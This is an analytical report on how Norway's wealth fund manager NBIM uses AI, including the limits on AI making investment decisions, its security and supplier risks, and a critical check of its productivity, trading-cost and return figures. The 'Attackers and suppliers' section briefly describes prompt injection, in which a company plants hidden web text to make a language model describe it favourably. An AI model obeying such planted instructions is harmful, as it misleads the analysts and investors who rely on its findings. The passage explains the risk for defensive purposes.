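The main difficulty is telling skill from luck. A manager whose trades beat the market 55 percent of the time is very good, but it takes nearly 400 independent trades to distinguish that record from coin-tossing with the usual 95 percent confidence. A long-term investor may need many years to make that many trades. If the simulator splits the record into trades before earnings, trades against the consensus and so on, each group is smaller, and some will look impressive by chance. A manager who makes bigger bets because of a lucky streak will lose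 more when it ends.

NBIM wants its managers to dare to go against the crowd, and it presents the simulator as part of that effort. A private score could help by showing a manager that her unpopular bets have tended to pay off. But if her colleagues and bosses also see the score, she may start avoiding contrarian trades, because they often look bad for years.

### What AI may decide

At the March 2026 seminar, fund officials said that AI did not yet make investment decisions at NBIM because the tools still made errors. Kirkeberg said the principle was for people to make better decisions by having AI do the analysis. In time, he said, "we're going to trust that the agent can make some of the decisions", but he expected these decisions to be limited and human monitoring to remain essential.

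Tangen told Reuters that some investment firms have automated their decisions, but he saw no hurry to do the same because the fund is a long-term investor and not a high-frequency trader. Reuters noted one exception to the rule, the use of AI to analyse when to trade and when not to. The rule therefore applies mainly to decisions about which companies to own. AI already has some influence on those decisions too, since NBIM lists generating "signals for investment decisions" among the uses of its models.

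NBIM does not appear to have changed the rule since. In June, Hjelde still described the bad apples agent as passing its findings to human analysts.

When it does change, the important difference will be between approving a decision and monitoring it. An analyst who monitors an agent, rather than approving each sale, finds a mistake only after money has moved. Undoing a large trade is expensive for a fund whose own trades push prices against it. It would be sensible to start with small, frequent decisions that are cheap to reverse, but NBIM has not said where it will start.

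The fund added AI to its risk management framework in 2023–2025 and promised guardrails in Strategy 28. In May 2026, just before Tangen spoke to parliament, Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, told it that the bank's Executive Board insists on responsible use of AI. She also warned that malicious actors can use the technology.

### Attackers and suppliers

Tangen gave the same warning, and called security a race in which NBIM must try to stay a step ahead. He admitted that it would sometimes fall short and said it needed procedures to detect and resolve incidents quickly. NBIM plans to use a "zero-trust architecture", a network design that checks every request for access, even from people and devices already inside the network. This limits the damage when an attacker steals an employee's password, and it would limit what a misbehaving AI agent could reach, provided NBIM gives the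 agent narrow permissions.

Someone can mislead a language model that reads the open web by planting text on a page, such as hidden instructions to describe a company favourably. A company with something to hide has a motive to try this on a large shareholder. Human review is better at catching false alarms than this kind of manipulation, because an analyst has no reason to review a company that the system didn't flag.

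NBIM also depends on suppliers it can't control. Anthropic's *Transforming the world's largest sovereign wealth fund with Agentic AI* (2025) advertises a webinar about NBIM's AI agents, presented jointly with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so the two suppliers are not entirely separate. An outside company also hosts NBIM's data platform, according to NBIM's *How to access the data*, a guide for members of the public who want to analyse the fund's holdings.

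*Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, warns that this kind of reliance on a few AI providers could make the financial system more fragile. If many funds use the same model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once. Nordic companies also have political concerns. Tine Austvoll Jensen, who runs Google in Norway, said at Arendalsuka that geopolitical unrest had made them cautious about American cloud services.

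Strategy 28 commits NBIM to managing its dependence on third parties so that it can recover faster from disruption. Building its own tools helps with part of this, because NBIM can replace a tool's language model and keep the rest. It already has models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Replacing a cloud provider would take much longer. NBIM was still moving data off the old platform at least five years after its first move to the cloud.

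## Measuring the results

NBIM measures the benefit of AI mainly by asking employees how much more productive it makes them. Tangen has set targets for the gain they report since 2023. NBIM also publishes its trading costs, staff numbers, management costs and returns, which don't depend on employees' impressions but are harder to connect to AI.

### Targets and reported gains

In June 2023, Thier reported that Tangen's first target was a 10 percent productivity improvement over the next 12 months. NBIM does not seem to have published a result at the end of that period. In May 2025, *Norway Wealth Fund is freezing hiring to focus on AI use* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that employees estimated their average gain at 15 percent in that year's internal surveys.

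Two months later the figure was about 20 percent, in a statement by Tangen that appears in FinTech Global's *Anthropic unveils Claude’s new finance-focused platform* (2025). At Arendalsuka in August he raised the target to 20 percent and hoped NBIM would be almost 50 percent more effective in two years, according to *Attacking on all sides*. So he announced the new target a month after saying that NBIM had more or less reached it. Perhaps he meant a further 20 percent each year, which would compound to 44 percent over two years. But in May 2026 Tangen told parliament that NBIM had reached "our target of a productivity gain of over 20 per cent", apparently counting from the start. (King dates the 20 percent goal to 2023, but Thier's report from the time gives 10.)

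The reported gain barely changed between July 2025 and May 2026, even though the models improved a great deal. Employees may have started comparing themselves with the previous year rather than with 2022. If the figure is accurate, NBIM is not on course to reach 50 percent by August 2027.

Tangen's figures for use are higher. He has said that all 680 employees use AI daily, and he told parliament that more than half write code themselves. He can't have meant "all" literally, since some employees will be on holiday or parental leave on any given day. He also didn't say whether the figure came from the survey or from usage logs. Daily use doesn't show how much productivity has risen, if at all.

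### What the survey can show

NBIM has not published the survey question, the response rate or the spread of answers. The closest it comes to giving the wording is in its 2025 annual report, where it writes that employees report an average increase of 20 percent "when using AI tools". This could mean that they get 20 percent more done overall, or only in the work where they use AI. An employee who uses AI for half her work and is 20 percent more productive in that half gets only 10 percent more done in total.

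The survey also asks people how much time AI saves them, which people are bad at judging. The research organisation METR tested this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, published in 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

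When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it no longer found a slowdown. In February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, though the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Models have improved since then, so AI is unlikely to be slowing NBIM's staff down.

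But the first trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. The programmers misjudged the effect by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had no career reason to overstate AI's benefits. NBIM's employees, by contrast, had heard their chief executive say that people who don't use AI will never be promoted. Employees could also underestimate the gains. A lawyer who writes a small program she would never have attempted before may not think of it as productivity.

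One alternative is to estimate the time saved on each task. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* does this for 100,000 conversations with Claude, estimating how long a professional would have needed without Claude and checking the method against tasks with recorded times. NBIM could do something similar for its own tasks, though it would be wise to have someone other than the AI supplier assess the results.

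Another check is to count what employees produce. Tangen told parliament that "we meet more companies", but the increase seems to be small. NBIM held 9,413 company meetings in 2023–2025, or about 3,140 a year, and King's figure for 2026 is roughly 3,200. Operational mishaps also stayed about the same, with 178 in 2025 and 175 the year before. Employees may be better prepared for the same number of meetings, but a count wouldn't show that.

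### The 213,000 hours

In a July 2025 statement, Tangen put the gain from Claude at about 20 percent, "equivalent to 213,000 hours". The statement also appears on Anthropic's web page *Transform financial services with Claude*. Someone probably calculated the hours from the percentage, rather than adding up the time saved on individual tasks. If 700 people each work 1,520 hours a year, 20 percent of their time is 212,800 hours.

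The DESK's *Roster of finance heavyweights welcomes Claude Finance with acclaim* mentions that NBIM had 703 employees according to its 2024 annual report. If the 213,000 hours are 20 percent of those employees' total working time, each works 1,515 hours a year, or about 40 weeks of 37.5 hours, which is reasonable after holidays and sick leave. NBIM has not explained the calculation, so this is an inference. If it is right, the 213,000 hours are just the 20 percent in another unit and add no evidence.

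The total of 213,000 hours would also be hard to reach with the tools NBIM has described. For example, if AI took over all 9,600 hours of preparation for company meetings, it would save less than 5 percent of that total. The rest would have to come from a very large number of small uses that nobody has timed.

### Trading costs

The following figures come from NBIM's annual reports, except for the headcounts for 2023 and 2024, which Rogelberg gives.

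| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund value at year-end (billion kroner) | 12,429 | 15,757 | 19,742 | 21,268 |
| Direct trading costs (billion kroner) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Indirect trading costs (billion kroner) | 16 | 16 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| Employees at year-end | 572 | 654 | 676 | 678 |
| Management costs (billion kroner) | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Relative return (basis points) | +87 | −18 | −45 | −28 |

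Direct trading costs are mostly commissions and taxes. Indirect costs are NBIM's estimate of what it loses because share prices move between the start and end of a trade.

Tangen told parliament that NBIM had cut trading costs by 30 percent, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025. In its report on the same period, NBIM also gives a reduction of about 30 percent, but puts it at 5.8 billion. Neither saving is visible in the table, where indirect costs fell by only 1.5 billion kroner from 2022 to 2025 while direct costs rose by 3.7 billion, raising the total from 20 to 22.2 billion.

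NBIM probably means that it saved this much compared with what the same trading would have cost by its old methods. Tangen's 4.8 billion is exactly 30 percent of the 16 billion kroner in indirect costs that NBIM started with. The 5.8 billion fits a different baseline. If NBIM had not saved it, indirect costs in 2025 would have been 20.3 billion, and 5.8 is 29 percent of that. Both figures could therefore describe the same improvement, one as a share of the old bill and the other as a share of what the new bill would have been. NBIM has not confirmed this. (The figures differ by exactly one billion, so a typing error is also possible.)

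If trading costs fell by 30 percent per krone traded while total indirect costs fell by only 9 percent, NBIM must have traded about 30 percent more. That is plausible for a fund that grew by 71 percent in three years, and NBIM says its activity was higher in 2025. But outsiders can't check it without trading volumes, and Global Trading's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund paid US$2 billion in transaction costs in 2024* reports that NBIM declined to comment on them.

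They also can't work out how much of the saving is due to AI. Tangen called AI "a significant component" of the measures. NBIM also credits block trades, better relationships with brokers, the reorganisation of its equity trading teams in 2023, less unnecessary trading and better market conditions. Tangen left out market conditions when he spoke to parliament. That probably doesn't explain why his figure is a billion lower, because his percentage should then have been lower too.

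The one hint about AI's share comes from *Attacking on all sides*, which reported in August 2025 that Tangen expected to save $400 million a year in trading costs and had achieved close to $100 million, or about a billion kroner. If the smaller figure covered only savings from AI, it would be about a fifth of the 4.8 billion kroner. But the article doesn't say that it did, and the savings may have grown since.

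To measure how AI affects trading costs, NBIM could let AI help plan a random half of its comparable orders, have traders plan the other half without it, and compare the costs. With more than 470,000 trades a year, it wouldn't have to wait long for an answer.

### Returns

A saving of 4.8 billion kroner is about 2 basis points of a fund worth 21,268 billion. In 2025 the fund's return was 28 basis points below the benchmark index. Real estate alone lowered the fund's return relative to the index by 46 basis points, so the other investments together added 18.

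In 2025 the fund trailed its index for the third year in a row, after beating it comfortably in 2021 and 2022. Those three years of underperformance coincided with Tangen's AI campaign, but AI can't reasonably be blamed for weak office and property markets. Nor can it be credited with the fund's 15.1 percent return in 2025, which came mainly from rising share prices.

The relative return is also far too noisy to reveal a saving of this size. In 2023–2025 it typically varied by about 33 basis points from year to year. With that much variation, it would take more than 800 years to distinguish an extra 2 basis points a year from chance with 95 percent confidence.

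The results of NBIM's own stock pickers are a fairer test, since AI helps them with research and the Investment Simulator scores their trades. In 2023–2025 their choices cost the fund about 2 basis points a year, compared with an average gain of 4 since 2013. There is no sign yet that AI has made them better at picking shares, but three years is a short time to judge long-term investments, and for much of it they lacked their current tools.

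### Staff and management costs

NBIM grew by almost a fifth while it was introducing AI, from 572 employees in 2022 to 678 in 2025. Most of the growth was in operations, IT security and risk management. Some of it came from existing human resources and communications staff moving over from the central bank.

Tangen told parliament in May 2025 that he did not expect staff numbers to rise further. Growth had already slowed to 22 people in 2024. He announced an end to growth, not the hiring freeze described in Bloomberg Law's *Norway Wealth Fund to Freeze Hiring as CEO Lauds AI Benefits* (2025), and NBIM has continued to recruit, including for its AI team.

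If employees really are 20 percent more productive, NBIM has gained the equivalent of about 135 people, more than it added in three years of hiring. That would be a good reason to stop increasing headcount. But a chief executive can do that whether or not the AI works, so the decision is better evidence of Tangen's confidence than of the productivity gain.

Tangen also says AI has ended the need to hire climate specialists. Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) quotes him calling AI "a real game-changer for how we work on climate". NBIM's climate plan for 2030 includes using AI to extract signals from its talks with companies. It is not clear how many people NBIM would otherwise have hired.

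Management costs rose by 44 percent in kroner between 2022 and 2025, partly because of higher fees to external managers and a weaker krone. (NBIM pays more than three quarters of its costs in foreign currency.) Internal management costs rose from roughly 3.7 billion to 4.5 billion kroner. As a share of the fund, they fell from 3.0 to 2.3 basis points because the fund grew much faster than the costs.

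Growth in total management costs slowed to only 2 percent in 2025, and costs would have fallen slightly without a change in how NBIM accounts for performance pay. This fits with the end of staff growth, but one year is limited evidence.

### Millions invested, billions returned

In March 2026, Tangen told Reuters that the fund had invested "millions of crowns" in AI and gained benefits "in the billions". He gave no exact amounts or timeframe.

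"Millions" could mean five million kroner or 900 million. NBIM's average fixed salary is about 1.65 million kroner, so the ten people in the AI team alone probably cost at least 16 million a year. The full cost also includes software licences, the hours that staff spend in training, and some share of the cloud and data work.

The billions can't come mainly from saved working time. NBIM paid 1.3 billion kroner in fixed salaries in 2025, and 20 percent of that is only 260 million. Most of the benefit must come from cheaper trading, or from better investment decisions that NBIM has not put a figure on. If it all comes from trading, AI would have to account for at least 40 percent of the 4.8 billion to return two billion kroner in a single year. Over several years a much smaller share would be enough, so the missing timeframe matters.

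Even so, the investment has probably paid off. If AI accounts for just a tenth of the reduction in trading costs, it saves 480 million kroner a year, which is likely well above what NBIM spends on the AI team and its licences.
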